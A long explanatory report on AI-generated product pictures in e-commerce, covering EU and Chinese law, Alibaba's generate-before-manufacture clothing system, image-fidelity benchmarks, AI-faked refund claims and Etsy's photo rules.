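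The exemption does not protect a marketplace from liability under consumer law if the average consumer would believe that the marketplace itself, or someone under its control, was supplying the product or the information. This could happen if the marketplace sold the sofa under its own name or did not clearly show who the seller was. In a 2022 trade mark case about Amazon, the Court of Justice treated similar facts as relevant to what shoppers believe, including that Amazon presented its own offers and other sellers' offers in the same way.

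The exemption also covers only information that users supply. A marketplace that itself generates a picture of the sofa cannot easily describe it as the seller's content. The Court held in 2011 that eBay could lose its protection if it took an active role, for example by optimising the presentation of sellers' offers. The Commission adds that a very large platform becomes a deployer under the AI Act if it uses an AI system for its own professional purposes, such as creating marketing pictures. A marketplace that loses the exemption isn't automatically liable, because a buyer or regulator must still identify a rule that it broke.

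Before a trader can use a marketplace to sell to people in the EU, the marketplace must also collect the trader's name, address, contact details, payment account and proof of identity, along with any trade register number. It must make its best efforts to check that these details are reliable, and show buyers the trader's name and contact details. If the details turn out to be false and the trader doesn't correct them, the marketplace must suspend the trader. These checks would make it harder for a seller like the fictitious bootmaker Henry to operate anonymously. They don't apply to marketplaces that are small businesses, or to a shop that sells only through its own website.

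A marketplace that learns that a trader has sold an illegal product must inform everyone who bought it in the previous six months. This duty would cover a banned magnetic toy, but probably not the sofa, which is legal to sell even though the picture used to advertise it was illegal. Other buyers may therefore never learn that the marketplace removed the listing for being misleading.

The AI Act does not require marketplaces to label sellers' generated pictures, although the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks that identify pictures as generated. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must reduce the serious risks their services create, and prominently marking realistic fake pictures is one measure they may choose. This measure covers fakes made with any tool, so it could include a picture painted by hand in ordinary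 editing software.

### A false picture with an accurate label

Suppose a trader lists a three-seat sofa on a marketplace for €900. The text describes "textured fabric and wooden legs". The trader generated the picture from a reference photograph, and it shows thick woollen loops and solid oak legs. The sofa that arrives has thin polyester fabric and softwood legs stained brown. The thumbnail and main picture carry a clear "AI-generated" label, and the file still has its signed metadata and watermark.

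The maker of the generator and the trader have both done what Article 50 requires. But a shopper who reads the label learns only that the scene was not photographed. She cannot tell whether the fabric, legs or colour differ from the real sofa's, or whether anything does. Because the picture is in a listing for one particular sofa, she can reasonably assume that it shows that sofa. The Commission confirms that labelling a deep fake does not make misleading advertising lawful.

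The trader might argue that the average consumer discounts a picture labelled as AI-generated. That would be more convincing if the label described how the product differs, for example by stating that the actual fabric is thinner and made of polyester. Even then, under the Sale of Goods Directive, a seller who wants to supply goods that fall short of what buyers can normally expect must specifically inform the buyer of the characteristic that differs, and the buyer must expressly and separately accept the difference. A label that says only that the picture is AI-generated meets neither condition.

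The buyer can therefore claim a remedy as if there were no label. Suppose she paid €900 for a sofa that is worth €800, and one like the sofa in the picture would be worth €1,200. Hers is worth a third less, so she could keep it and get back a third of the price, or €300. If she sends the marketplace a notice with photographs, its staff must also disregard the label when they decide whether the listing is illegal.

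If the trader had instead generated an accurate picture of the polyester sofa and left off the label, the trader might owe a fine under the AI Act, but the buyer would have no claim that the sofa failed to match the picture.

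## Alibaba's clothes sold from generated pictures before they are made

Some merchants on Alibaba's shopping platforms sell clothes before they are made. *Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the system behind these sales. It generates photorealistic pictures of garments on digital models, and the merchant starts production only after enough shoppers have ordered. When a shopper pays, there is no garment to compare with the picture, and whether she gets what she saw depends on how closely the factory matches it later.

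### From a typed description to a dress

Clothing merchants normally design a garment, have a factory make it, photograph it on a model and then list it. With Alibaba's system, a merchant types a few phrases describing the picture she wants, such as a slim-fit, v-neck dress with long sleeves on a long-haired model, and the software suggests professional terms. A diffusion model then generates several candidate pictures, and the merchant picks the ones she likes or revises the description. According to Lin and colleagues, this cuts the time to launch a product from months to days.

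If orders for a garment pass a threshold, which Lin and colleagues don't specify, the merchant has it made. Otherwise, she can refund the buyers. Lin and colleagues explain that a merchant who lists many designs quickly will always have some best-sellers, and the profit on those covers the cost of refunding the rest, so she carries almost no risk of unsold stock.

Suppose a merchant lists twenty generated dresses. Three get enough orders to be made, and the other seventeen get ten orders each. Under the old method, she might have been left with unsold stock of those seventeen designs. Now 170 shoppers get refunds after waiting for nothing. Each loses much less than the merchant would have, but the paper doesn't report how many shoppers this happens to or how long they wait.

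Lin and colleagues say they concentrate on fashion because factories can easily work from design pictures alone, but they report no test of this. A picture of the front of a dress doesn't show the back, the lining, the seams or the weight of the cloth, so someone at the factory has to decide all of these.

### What the training rewards

The developers trained one model to predict which pictures a merchant will choose and another to generate the pictures. The target for the predicting model is

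p_i = y_i / Σ_j y_j

Here y_i is 1 if the merchant chose picture i and 0 if she didn't, and the sum runs over all the pictures in the group. If she chose the first two of four candidates, the sum is 2 and the targets are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0.

The model scores each candidate against the description and the merchant's profile, such as her usual style and price level, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. Four equal scores give shares of 0.25 each. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty for the gap between the shares and their targets. In this example, the penalty is about 2.25 for equal shares and would be about 1.39 if the shares matched the targets exactly. If the merchant rejects every candidate, the formula for the targets divides zero by zero and gives no result, so training can't use the rounds in which she liked the designs least.

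The trained model ranked a chosen picture above a rejected one about 96 per cent of the time on Alibaba's own data, with five pictures in each group. The best general-purpose model in the comparison did so 71 per cent of the time. Merchants' tastes evidently differ in ways that the typed description doesn't capture.

The generator has a separate objective. The developers keep a frozen copy of it, and for each picture they compare how well the new and old versions predict the noise that they have added:

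s = ‖ε − ε_new‖² − ‖ε − ε_old‖²

A negative s means the new version predicts the noise better. Training lowers s for the pictures the merchant chose relative to s for every picture she rejected in the same group, which makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like the chosen ones.

Both objectives use only the description, the pictures, the merchant's profile and her choices. Neither has a term for whether a factory can sew the dress, in what fabric or at what cost. If a merchant likes two pictures equally, both count equally in training, even if one shows a dress that nobody could make. An experienced designer may well reject dresses that can't be made, so her choices would carry some information about manufacture, but a merchant who can refund her buyers has less reason to be strict.

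In the paper's case study, two stores submitted the same description of a dress, which mentioned neither bell sleeves nor sequins. The generator followed each store's past choices, giving one minimalist designs with bell sleeves and the other luxurious designs with sequins. If shoppers order the sequinned dress, the factory has to work out from the picture how many sequins it has and how to attach them.

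Alibaba could in principle train on a stricter signal, counting a design as a success only if a factory made it and few buyers returned it.

### Expert scores and sales

Lin and colleagues asked six fashion designers and two retail specialists to rate pictures of generated and human-designed garments without knowing which were which. The experts rated six aspects of the garments as 0 (poor), 1 (average) or 2 (good). The generated garments' overall score was 94 per cent of the human-designed garments' score. They came closest on colour coordination, at 98 per cent, and did worst on craft design, at 82 per cent (1.45 against 1.76).

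The pictures were weakest on craft design, which is presumably the aspect closest to how someone would put the garment together, and so the one a factory most needs to be right. The experts also saw only pictures of garments that had not been made, so their score of 1.52 for material quality rates only how good the cloth looks.

Shoppers clicked on the generated garments 17.81 per cent more often in search results, and 13.35 per cent more often in recommendations, than on the human-designed ones in the same store. The conversion rate, the share of visitors to a listing who buy, was 17.27 per cent higher. These are relative increases. If 10,000 people see a store's human-designed dress in search results, and 500 click on it and 25 buy it, a generated dress with the reported average increases would get about 589 clicks and 34 or 35 orders. The paper doesn't say whether the conversion rate leaves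 out garments that merchants decided not to make, so some of the orders it counts may have been refunded.

Comparing items within a store removes differences between stores, such as reputation and number of followers. Alibaba also treated both kinds of item equally when it directed search and recommendation traffic. But the dresses being compared were different. Lin and colleagues suggest that sales were higher because the digital models make the pictures more attractive than many small shops could manage, and because the faster process keeps designs closer to current fashion. Only the first reason is an effect of the pictures, so a shop that photographed a fashionable new dress in the ordinary way might also have sold more.

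To isolate the effect of the picture, a store could have one of the generated dresses made and photograph it. It would then show the generated picture to a random half of its shoppers and the photograph to the rest, at the same price and on the same days. Any difference in clicks would come from the picture. If shoppers who saw the generated picture returned the dress more often, the picture probably led them to expect a better dress than the one they received.

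The first version of the paper, from March 2025, has no figures on returns and no comparison of finished garments with their pictures. The abstract of the revised version, from December 2025, reports a 7.9 per cent decrease in the return rate compared with human-designed items. That is somewhat reassuring, because garments that looked nothing like their pictures would probably have been returned more often. But merchants made only the popular generated designs, while unpopular human-designed items were already in stock and could still be sold and returned. The lower return rate might therefore reflect the selection of popular designs rather than how closely the garments matched their pictures.

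Returns are also an incomplete measure of disappointment. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a study of field experiments in online retail, followed orders for a year and found that return rates and customer ratings did not get worse after generative AI was introduced. It cautions that some dissatisfied buyers keep the goods because returning them is too much trouble.

### Keeping a real product unchanged

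Much of the 2025 and 2026 research on generated product images deals with products that already exist and that the seller has photographed. The generator has to change the surroundings without altering the product. Alibaba works on this too. Alizila's *Taobao and Tmall Upgrades Consumer Shopping Experience and Merchant Support Through AI* shows product pictures with a choice of AI-made backgrounds.

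A mask can protect a product by marking which pixels the model may change. Pinterest's background tool uses one to keep the product's own pixels. Virtual try-on software puts a garment from one picture onto a person in another. Its mask protects the person's face and the room, but the model fills in the clothes, so the mask does nothing to keep the sleeves the right length.

Early try-on software estimated the person's pose, divided the picture into parts of the body and stretched the picture of the garment to fit. This could distort the print on a shirt, but the print still came from the original picture. Newer systems use diffusion models and large editing models, which redraw the garment on the person with suitable folds and shadows. The results look far more natural, but the model now generates every detail of the garment, including the buttons. Some developers have also stopped using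 a mask to mark the area to be redrawn. *CURVTON-205K* (2026), a dataset for try-on without masks, includes a checklist of errors such as impossible cuts and duplicated or invented parts of a garment.

Image generators reproduce small details least accurately, even when designed to preserve them. *HiFi-Inpaint* (2026) describes a model that fills part of a picture of a person with a product from a reference photograph. On real photographs, the model scored 60.5 for structural similarity, where identical pictures would score 100, and 44.1 on a version of the measure for fine detail such as text, logos and patterns. Both were the best scores in the comparison.

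Reference conditioning, in which a model generates a new picture with the product photograph as a guide, involves a trade-off between matching the photograph and following written instructions. In tests for *RefAdGen* (2025), which places products from phone photographs in advertising scenes, methods that relied heavily on the reference followed the instructions less well. Khanna and colleagues found an extreme case when they trained an editing model to maximise the visual similarity between the product before and after editing. The model learned to reproduce the original picture and ignore the requested edit. Its similarity scores were excellent, but its aesthetics score, given by an AI judge, fell from 8.2 to 5.4. The researchers considered the model unusable for advertising, though a buyer might have preferred its unaltered pictures.

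A different reward worked better. A second model writes a caption for the edited picture, and the training software compares it with the original product description. The software also checks the text on the product. This leaves the editing model free to change the scene, but the caption comparison can only catch changes that a caption would mention, so it would almost always miss a dropped stitch in a lampshade.

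### Measuring the errors

To test editing models, Khanna and colleagues built a benchmark of 174 product pictures in eight categories, including drinks, electronics and cosmetics. Each product has five to twelve words printed on it. Each picture comes with five editing instructions, such as putting a bottle on a bathroom shelf, which makes 870 tests.

After each edit, software reads the words on the product. For each word, it counts the single-character changes needed to restore the original and divides by the word's length. It adds up the results, so a word with every letter wrong adds 1. The model HiDream-E1-1 averaged 3.88, Google's Nano Banana 1.19, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 0.33 and FLUX.1 Kontext 0.15. Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 started at 1.07, equivalent to about one entirely wrong word per picture, and improved to 0.21 after training on the researchers' data.

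GPT-o3-mini wrote the descriptions of the products in this benchmark, including brand names, and GPT-Image-1 turned them into pictures, so the researchers knew exactly which words belonged on each product. Because the products are generated, the benchmark measures how well a model preserves a picture. If a seller's reference photograph shows the wrong shade of green, a model can reproduce it perfectly and get full marks.

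Text scores also give every character equal weight. *AdSpark* (2026), a benchmark for product videos, calculates text fidelity as 1 − d/|y|, where d is the number of character changes and |y| is the length of the original text. If a generated sunscreen bottle reads "SPF 30" instead of "SPF 50", one of six characters is wrong, counting the space, so the text scores 0.83 even though it misstates what the buyer most needs to know. A slightly garbled brand name could score lower without harming the buyer.

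Clothes have less text on them than many products, but a generated picture can get more of their other features wrong. In *Beyond Global Realism*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), who are mainly from Alibaba's Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Tmall, scored seven aspects of a garment separately, because a try-on picture can get the colour right and the neckline wrong. Scores run from 1 (complete failure) to 5 (near-perfect preservation). The table gives average scores on 300 test pictures for a fast version of Qwen-Image-Edit, before and after the researchers trained it to improve on these aspects.

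| Aspect of the garment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouette | 4.04 | 4.24 |
| Colour | 3.68 | 4.01 |
| Neckline and sleeves | 3.63 | 3.85 |
| Material texture | 3.61 | 3.88 |
| Main decoration and structure | 3.08 | 3.44 |
| Fine details such as buttons | 3.05 | 3.52 |
| Logo | 2.23 | 2.80 |

A logo scores 2 if it is in roughly the right place but no longer identifies the brand, and 3 if it is recognisable in outline but badly blurred or deformed. Even after training, the average logo scored below 3. For texture, a 3 means that the cloth looks similar but seems to be made of a different material, such as wool that looks like polyester.

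The scores come from an AI model that the researchers also used as the reward in training, so some of the improvement could come from fitting the pictures to that model's scoring. As a check, ten experts compared pictures from before and after training without knowing which were which, and they preferred the trained version on every aspect. FID, a widely used measure of general realism, barely changed, from 92.27 to 90.91. It compares the statistics of whole sets of pictures, so a set can be rated realistic even if many of the logos are wrong.

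A marketplace might hope to use a scoring model like this to check sellers' pictures automatically. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on about 1,600 try-on pictures that five experts had rated. The model separated faithful results (4 or 5) from unfaithful ones (3 or below) with a balanced accuracy of 76.6 per cent, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.5. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The model was also given a reference picture of the garment, which a marketplace may not have.

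The difficulty of the test pictures matters too. *Oxygen-TryOn* (2026) notes that the two standard benchmarks for try-on mostly use clean product shots and studio models against plain backgrounds. Its own benchmark has 1,000 tests collected from real scenes. In half of them, the model has to take the garment from a picture of another person wearing it. *Tstars-Tryon 1.0* (2026) reports that try-on becomes much harder when a model has to combine a top, trousers and accessories from separate pictures.

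None of these measures deals properly with size. Xu and colleagues, who built Alibaba's main-image system, have judges score product fidelity separately from how well the product fits into the scene, and they count scale in the scene score. Judges assess whether the scale looks coherent, which doesn't require checking it against the product's measurements. The overall score is the average of five such scores, so a picture that shows a small handbag as a large one could get 10 for fidelity, 4 for fit with the scene and 9 on each of the other three, for an overall score of 8.2.

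Try-on has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues' seven aspects cover whether the dress in the picture has the right cut and length, but not whether a medium would fit a particular customer. A shopper who sees herself in a well-fitting dress may take the picture as evidence that the real dress will fit, which could affect whether she returns it. *OpenVTON-Bench* (2026), another try-on benchmark, lists deceptive fashion pictures and unrealistic bodies as possible misuses of the technology.

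### When a picture of a future garment is an honest promise

Tailors and furniture makers were taking orders for goods they had not yet made, using sketches and samples, long before image generators existed. Customers understand that a sketch is a plan and expect the finished product to differ from it a little. But a photorealistic image of a dress on a model makes it look as though someone has already sewn and worn the dress.

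Abell's test for photographs is that a picture is informative if it would have looked different had the object been different. A picture of an unmade dress fails this test, but the dress can depend on the picture instead. If the merchant had chosen the picture with plain sleeves, the factory would have cut plain sleeves. An architect's drawing tells people about a future building in much the same way, and how far they should trust it depends on the builders.

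A merchant who sells a dress from a generated picture needs good reason to think that a factory can make it for the price, in a cloth that hangs the way the picture shows. She may have good reason if the same factory has made similar dresses for her before, but not if she only picked the prettiest of five candidates, however well the system has learned her taste.

The shopper also needs to be told that the dress hasn't been made, that the merchant will decide whether to make it based on orders, and by what date she will get either the dress or a refund. This matters a great deal if she wants it for a wedding in three weeks. A label saying that the picture is AI-generated wouldn't be enough, since merchants can also generate pictures of dresses they already have in stock. Lin and colleagues don't describe what merchants told shoppers.

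A full refund does not fully compensate a shopper whose dress is never made, though a merchant might say it does. She has lost time, and perhaps the chance to buy another dress while it was in stock. More importantly, the merchant's argument does not apply to a shopper who receives a dress in thinner cloth with half the sequins, and who then has to argue about whether it matches the picture.

Alibaba's own rules are unclear on whether merchants can sell unmade clothes from generated pictures. Taobao began a campaign against fake generated product images on 27 March 2025, the day before Lin and colleagues first posted their paper. Taobao intercepted nearly 100,000 pictures, according to the OECD's *Taobao Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Fake Product Images* (2025). The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, quoted the company as banning generated pictures that "misrepresent actual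 items". When a shopper orders an unmade dress, no actual item exists yet. On a literal reading, the picture can't break the rule until the factory has produced something different. On a stricter reading, a merchant breaks the rule as soon as they present a planned dress as a finished one. The stricter reading protects shoppers better because it applies while they can still change their minds.

Merchants could remove much of the uncertainty without giving up the savings. Once a design passed the threshold, the merchant could have one sample made, send a photograph of it to everyone who had ordered, and let them cancel before the factory made the rest. The merchant would pay for one sample per successful design and nothing for the failures. The number of cancellations would also show how much the dress differed from its picture, and Alibaba could use it to train the generator on more than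 merchants' taste.

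## China's complaints, labels and refund disputes

Zhou Ting, a Chinese university student, ordered a dress on pre-sale and waited a month for it. The shop's generated pictures showed smooth, glossy fabric and a neat cut, but the dress that arrived was wrinkled and had a different hem, according to *89.0%受访者感觉当前AI卖家秀与收到实物差距大* (刘, 2026). Zhou said sellers used to retouch photographs of real products but can now invent any detail.

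*95.8%受访者感觉AI卖家秀让自己“没底”* (杜, 2026) reported that when she complained, apparently about the same dress, the shop insisted its pictures were photographs of the product. She returned the dress and blocked the shop. The shop may have had the dress made from the picture, as merchants do with Alibaba's design system, but nobody has reported whether it did.

Another shopper, identified by the pseudonym Li Qiao, found a coat listing that showed the collar with buttons in one close-up, no buttons in another and lace trim in a third. When she asked which was correct, the shop told her to go by the picture of the model and suggested that the light might have caused the difference. As with the crocheted cows on Etsy, the seller may have generated each view separately.

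### A poll of 1,334 shoppers

Both women spoke to China Youth Daily, a national newspaper, for its survey on generated product images during Singles' Day, the shopping festival that peaks on 11 November. Of the 1,334 people who answered, 81.5 per cent had noticed more such images than before, and 33.9 per cent had noticed a marked increase. The newspaper also reported that 89.0 per cent considered them an upgraded form of *zhaopian*, a pun that replaces the second character of the Chinese word for "photograph" with one that means "cheat".

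Respondents most often named clothes, shoes and bags as the goods with misleading generated images (53.8 per cent), followed by cosmetics and skincare (46.8 per cent) and home furnishings (37.4 per cent). The most common complaint was about colour (58.6 per cent), followed by the wrong cut or details (50.2 per cent), and 36.9 per cent complained of invented materials.

The newspaper collected the answers through wenjuan.com, an online questionnaire service. It did not explain how it invited people or how many declined. Shoppers who were already annoyed by generated images had more reason to take part, and the word *zhaopian* may have encouraged them to agree. Women made up 60 per cent of the respondents and people born in the 1960s only 1.3 per cent. In one headline, the newspaper also misreported the 89.0 per cent as the share of people who found a large gap between the pictures and the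 goods.

The poll can't show what share of listings use generated images or how often buyers receive something different. Clothes may top the list partly because people buy many of them online. Of the respondents, 51.4 per cent were sure that a generated image had misled them, and 35.2 per cent suspected it but could not tell whether the image was generated. Some of those who were sure may be wrong, since a flattering photograph can cause the same disappointment.

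Respondents' most common condition for accepting generated images was a prominent label (62.7 per cent), followed by real close-up photographs (57.6 per cent) and accurate depiction of material, cut and colour (53.8 per cent). Zhou wanted both a label and an image that matched the product.

Chinese regulators and consumer associations do not appear to have published a count of complaints about generated product images. The closest substitute is Taobao's figure of nearly 100,000 pictures blocked in one month, which includes heavily retouched photographs, according to 华龙网's *AI电商图失真失序* (2026). This figure measures how many pictures Taobao blocked, not how many buyers received the wrong goods.

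### Who has to label a picture

China has required labels on generated content since 1 September 2025, when the China Internet Information Office's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect. A mandatory national standard sets the format. The measures distinguish a visible label, which users can readily notice, from an embedded label, which software adds to the file's data. On a picture, the visible label must be prominent. The embedded label records that the content is generated, who provided the generator, and a number for the content, according to 央视网's *人工智能生成合成内容标识、传播、审核等如何发展?*.

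The measures divide the work among three parties:

- Providers of image generators add the labels. They may supply a picture without the visible label if the user asks for one and has accepted responsibility for labelling it. They must then keep a record for at least six months.
- Platforms check uploaded files for an embedded label and tell the public if they find one. If there is none but the user declares the picture as generated, the platform marks it as possibly generated. If there is neither but the platform detects traces of generation, it marks the picture as suspected.
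- Users who publish generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool, as the law firm Linklaters summarises the duty.

The measures prohibit anyone from maliciously removing, forging or hiding a label, or supplying tools for doing so. They set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws.

Fang Caihong, a lawyer quoted in 华龙网's *AI模特“攻占”双十一* (2026), counts merchants as users under these rules when they post pictures of generated models. Chinese merchants must therefore declare a generated picture even if it shows the product accurately, whereas EU sellers need a visible label only for deep fakes. Chinese marketplaces, unlike those in the EU, must also look for unlabelled pictures.

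### Three legs and no label

More than a year after the measures took effect, reporters from The Paper, a Shanghai news site, easily found unlabelled pictures that appeared to be generated. A Taobao shop showed a girl whose hand bent in an impossible way, but its staff said the pictures were photographs of the real goods. A listing on Pinduoduo, a discount marketplace, showed a model with three legs and gave her height, weight, measurements and the size she had tried on.

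Shoppers use those numbers to choose a size. A company that makes such pictures told The Paper that merchants could have whatever measurements they liked. If a buyer orders a medium because it appears to fit a model of her height, she may be relying on a picture of a garment that nobody tried on.

Generated pictures appeal to merchants largely because they are cheaper. One photographer quoted The Paper at least 200 to 300 yuan for nine photographs of a garment, but from 6 yuan for each generated picture, or 54 yuan for nine. He produced a generated sample in half an hour. Another company offered pictures without an AI watermark. This would be lawful if the company had obtained them under the exception for unlabelled pictures and the merchant then declared them as AI-generated, but not if the company had maliciously removed the labels.

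Taobao's own rules ban generated images that don't match the goods and also treat an excessively artificial look as a violation. 虎嗅网's *当AI图“入侵”服装电商* (2026) lists the penalties as lost points, less exposure and removal of the listing. In July 2026 Taobao and its sister marketplace Tmall reportedly began to demote or hide products whose sellers had generated many near-identical pictures from one original.

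Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced a labelling tool in September 2025, along with software that reads and writes embedded labels. The Paper still found Douyin shops with images of models who had no heads. The social network Xiaohongshu asks users to declare generated posts and labels any undeclared ones it detects.

In August 2026 Pinduoduo announced that it would remove or ban goods advertised with certain generated pictures, including those that break the laws of physics or biology. The physics and biology rule clearly covers the picture of the three-legged model, but it doesn't cover a picture of a normally proportioned model in a silk dress when the dress delivered is polyester.

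Taobao's customer service took a similar position that month, after several users were shown a cream sweater on a model with two arms on one side and half an arm on the other. When asked about the picture, customer service called it false advertising and said users could report it, according to 潇湘晨报's *女装商品图惊现“两只半”手臂，网店AI图被吐槽“惊悚”* (2026). The extra arm is evidence of how the picture was made, but the sweater could be exactly as shown. Rules aimed at malformed bodies will also catch fewer pictures as generators improve, while wrong fabrics will remain just as hard to see.

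### Returns and triple damages

Online shoppers in China can return most goods within seven days of delivery without giving a reason. As in the EU, they don't have to prove that the picture was false, but they usually pay the return postage. The right does not cover perishable or custom-made goods, and it is less useful for large ones. Wu Zhiyuan, who was furnishing a home, sent back a bed and a shelf unit nearly two metres high. Packing and shipping them was so much trouble that he decided to buy from physical shops instead.

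If the seller committed fraud, the consumer can claim a refund plus damages of three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan in damages. A buyer could claim 1,200 yuan in total for a 300-yuan dress (900 in damages plus the 300 refund), and 600 yuan for a 100-yuan dress, where the minimum applies.

The extra money depends on the seller's intent, so this claim is harder than one under the EU's rules on misleading practices. Fang thinks a generated picture isn't fraudulent if it shows the goods truthfully and the merchant neither hides the label nor lies to the buyer. A large mismatch and a false statement from customer service could together establish intent. An expert quoted in 央视新闻's *卖家秀模特长三条腿？* (2026) also looked for both a substantial difference and deliberate concealment.

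In a case like Zhou's, a photograph of the hem would support a claim that the dress didn't match its pictures. To claim triple damages, she would also want the messages in which the shop insisted that the pictures were real, and evidence that they were not. The missing label alone would not entitle her to triple damages, although Fang thinks it can violate a consumer's right to information if it misleads her.

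*专门找谎称实拍的AI图商家索赔，这行得通吗？* (慢速开箱, 2026) reports that the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered a merchant to give a refund and pay triple damages. The merchant had promised that all its pictures were real photographs, but the model pictures were generated and the clothes were visibly different. The article gives no date, case number or party names, and according to a notice at the end, AI wrote it from public information. It is weak evidence that the ruling exists, though the reported reasoning fits what the lawyers say.

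Buyers also need to save the listing, because a seller can edit it after the sale. One shopper ordered pre-sale clothes that were shown in generated pictures and described as 95 per cent cotton. After the shop sent them, she found that the description had changed to a fabric with no cotton. A marketplace that keeps a copy of each listing at the time of the order could settle that dispute without examining any photograph.

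### Buyers who invent the damage

In the best-documented court case over false pictures in Chinese online retail, the buyer faked the pictures. A man surnamed Tan, from Hengshan County in Hunan, used AI to make good fruit look spoiled, claimed refunds without returning the fruit, and then resold it. He obtained more than 16,000 yuan in four months. The court sentenced him to a year in prison, taking into account a 2024 fraud conviction (徐, 2026, *AI修图骗退款获刑*).

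Because of him, several marketplaces classified the whole county as high-risk, according to 山西卫视's *因为一个人全县被电商平台拉黑？* (2026), and for a time people there could not buy durians or cherries online.

For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who had dealt with refund fraud. Seventeen had worked for merchants and thirteen for platforms, with one person counted in both groups. The merchants sold food, cosmetics, clothes and general goods, mostly on Taobao, Pinduoduo and Douyin. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average.

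The merchants described pictures of mould on fresh fruit, cracks in shoes and snapped phone cases. This kind of fraud once took some skill with editing software, but now almost anyone can attempt it. One merchant found that a buyer had used the same picture to claim compensation from four shops. Another said that buyers risk nothing by trying, because they still have the goods if the claim fails.

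Many merchants give refunds even when they suspect a forgery. Twelve of the seventeen complained that it is far more burdensome for them to gather proof than for a buyer to make a claim. A fruit seller earned about one yuan on an order, too little to justify the time needed to report a buyer. Eleven worried about their reputation, since a bad review can lower a shop's ranking and cost it more than the refund.

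### How a platform decides

Most refund disputes go first to an automated system, which may approve the refund, offer a settlement or pass the claim to a person. According to one platform worker, refunds without a return are usually approved directly if they are for 20 yuan or less, and the platform absorbs the loss. Another thought that such claims should not go through automatically at all, so practice seems to vary.

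For larger claims, staff weigh the price, whether the picture fits the buyer's description, and the buyer's history. A buyer whose account is in good standing may get the first few refunds with little scrutiny, while staff manually review claims from buyers who have already made many. If staff suspect a forgery, they may ask for more pictures or a video, or consult a supervisor. One worker said they approve a claim by default if they can't find a problem with the evidence.

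The merchant then has to disprove the damage. One merchant who filmed every shipment said platforms rejected a buyer's claim only when the seller had very strong evidence. Such footage is less useful to sellers of fresh food, because fruit that was sound when it left the warehouse may have spoiled in transit. Some platforms also refund the buyer before the returned goods reach the merchant. If the parcel contains something else, the merchant then finds it very hard to recover the money.

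The study can't show how common this fraud is because the sample was small and merchants may have missed good forgeries or mistaken honest complaints for false ones. Zhang and colleagues also didn't interview buyers, so the study has no accounts from people whose genuine photographs a platform rejected.

Platforms and officials have begun to help merchants. In January 2026, Taobao and Tmall introduced a model that checks pictures in refund claims, according to the OECD's *Taobao and Tmall Deploy AI to Combat Fraudulent Refunds with Fake Images* (2026). In *对市十六届人大四次会议第0462号代表建议的答复* (2026), Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) supports an appeal channel for merchants, video in place of photographs, and risk controls based on how often a buyer claims refunds. It also concedes that detection is expensive and not yet accurate enough.

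### When neither picture settles the matter

Buyers' photographs used to be a good way to expose a misleading listing. Those posted under the "crystal" mug advertisement, for instance, showed other shoppers what they would receive. This worked because people assumed that an ordinary buyer had photographed a real mug. A seller accused of using a false picture can now claim that the buyer's photograph is fake, and the platform's staff may be unable to tell who is right.

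Customer reviews have the same problem. In the China Youth Daily poll, 45.6 per cent of respondents complained of fake customer pictures or praise generated to go with a seller's images. For *买家秀都AI生成了？* (罗 and 徐, 2026), Beijing News reporters ordered goods and ran customers' supposed photographs through a checking tool in the national anti-fraud centre's app, which classified the pictures from the suspect accounts as generated. Such tools make mistakes, but The Paper also found a glowing Taobao review whose picture showed the customer with three feet.

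Better detection would help less than it might seem, because most claims are probably honest. Suppose a marketplace receives 1,000 refund claims with photographs, 40 of them forged, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the forgeries but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine photographs. The detector would flag 36 forgeries and 48 genuine photographs, so rejecting every flagged claim would turn away more honest buyers than dishonest ones. If an embedded label survives, it works equally well on pictures from sellers and buyers.

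A detector also can't show whether the goods match the listing. If a buyer uses an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph of a dress with the wrong hem, the picture is partly generated, but her complaint is still justified.

The goods themselves are the best evidence, so some merchants offer an exchange, or a refund on return, and become suspicious if the buyer insists on money without a return. This works reasonably well for a dress, which Zhou could post back, but badly for Wu's bed, because an honest buyer may also prefer partial compensation to packing it up again. Video from several angles makes forgery harder for now, but merchants said that most buyers declined to film themselves opening the parcel, and generators are getting better at video.

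Zhang and colleagues suggest that merchants attach codes or random patterns to each parcel, so that a photograph can be tied to one shipment. That should stop a buyer from using the same picture to claim refunds from four shops, but it would not show that the mould beside the code was real. Someone would have to examine the fruit to establish that, and an inspection is not worth paying for on an order that earns the seller one yuan, so the outcome depends on whether the platform believes the buyer or the seller by default.

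## Etsy's rule of one unaltered photograph

Etsy, an American marketplace known for handmade goods, now requires most sellers to include "at least one unaltered photo of the actual item against a ..." in each listing. It announced the rule on 22 October 2026, and *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the announcement. Sellers may add AI-assisted pictures if these accurately represent what the buyer will receive.

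### The old rules and the new ones

Etsy had already generally ruled out renderings and stock photos in its *Listing Image Requirements* (2018). In the version dated 9 July 2024, it told sellers to use their own photographs of the finished product, with exceptions for customised goods and for designs printed on standard items. Neither version mentions retouching or image generators, so a jeweller could deepen the blue of a stone with editing software and still call the photograph original.

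Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* gives the fullest account of the new exceptions. Radar Digital is a small trade outlet, but its description of printed goods closely matches Etsy's 2024 text. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| Listing | July 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finished item | Seller's own photographs of the product | At least one unedited photograph of the item, against a real background |
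| Further pictures of it | Also original photographs | Edited or AI-assisted pictures, if accurate |
| Seller's design printed on a standard item | Seller may use a mockup | Seller may use a mockup |
| Customised item | First picture must show a similar finished item | Real photographs of earlier work |
| Pattern or recipe | No separate image rule | Unedited photograph of a real finished result |

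Sellers of digital goods such as printable files must show a preview of the content. If a product has nothing to show, they may use a representative picture, even a generated one, as long as it doesn't mislead.

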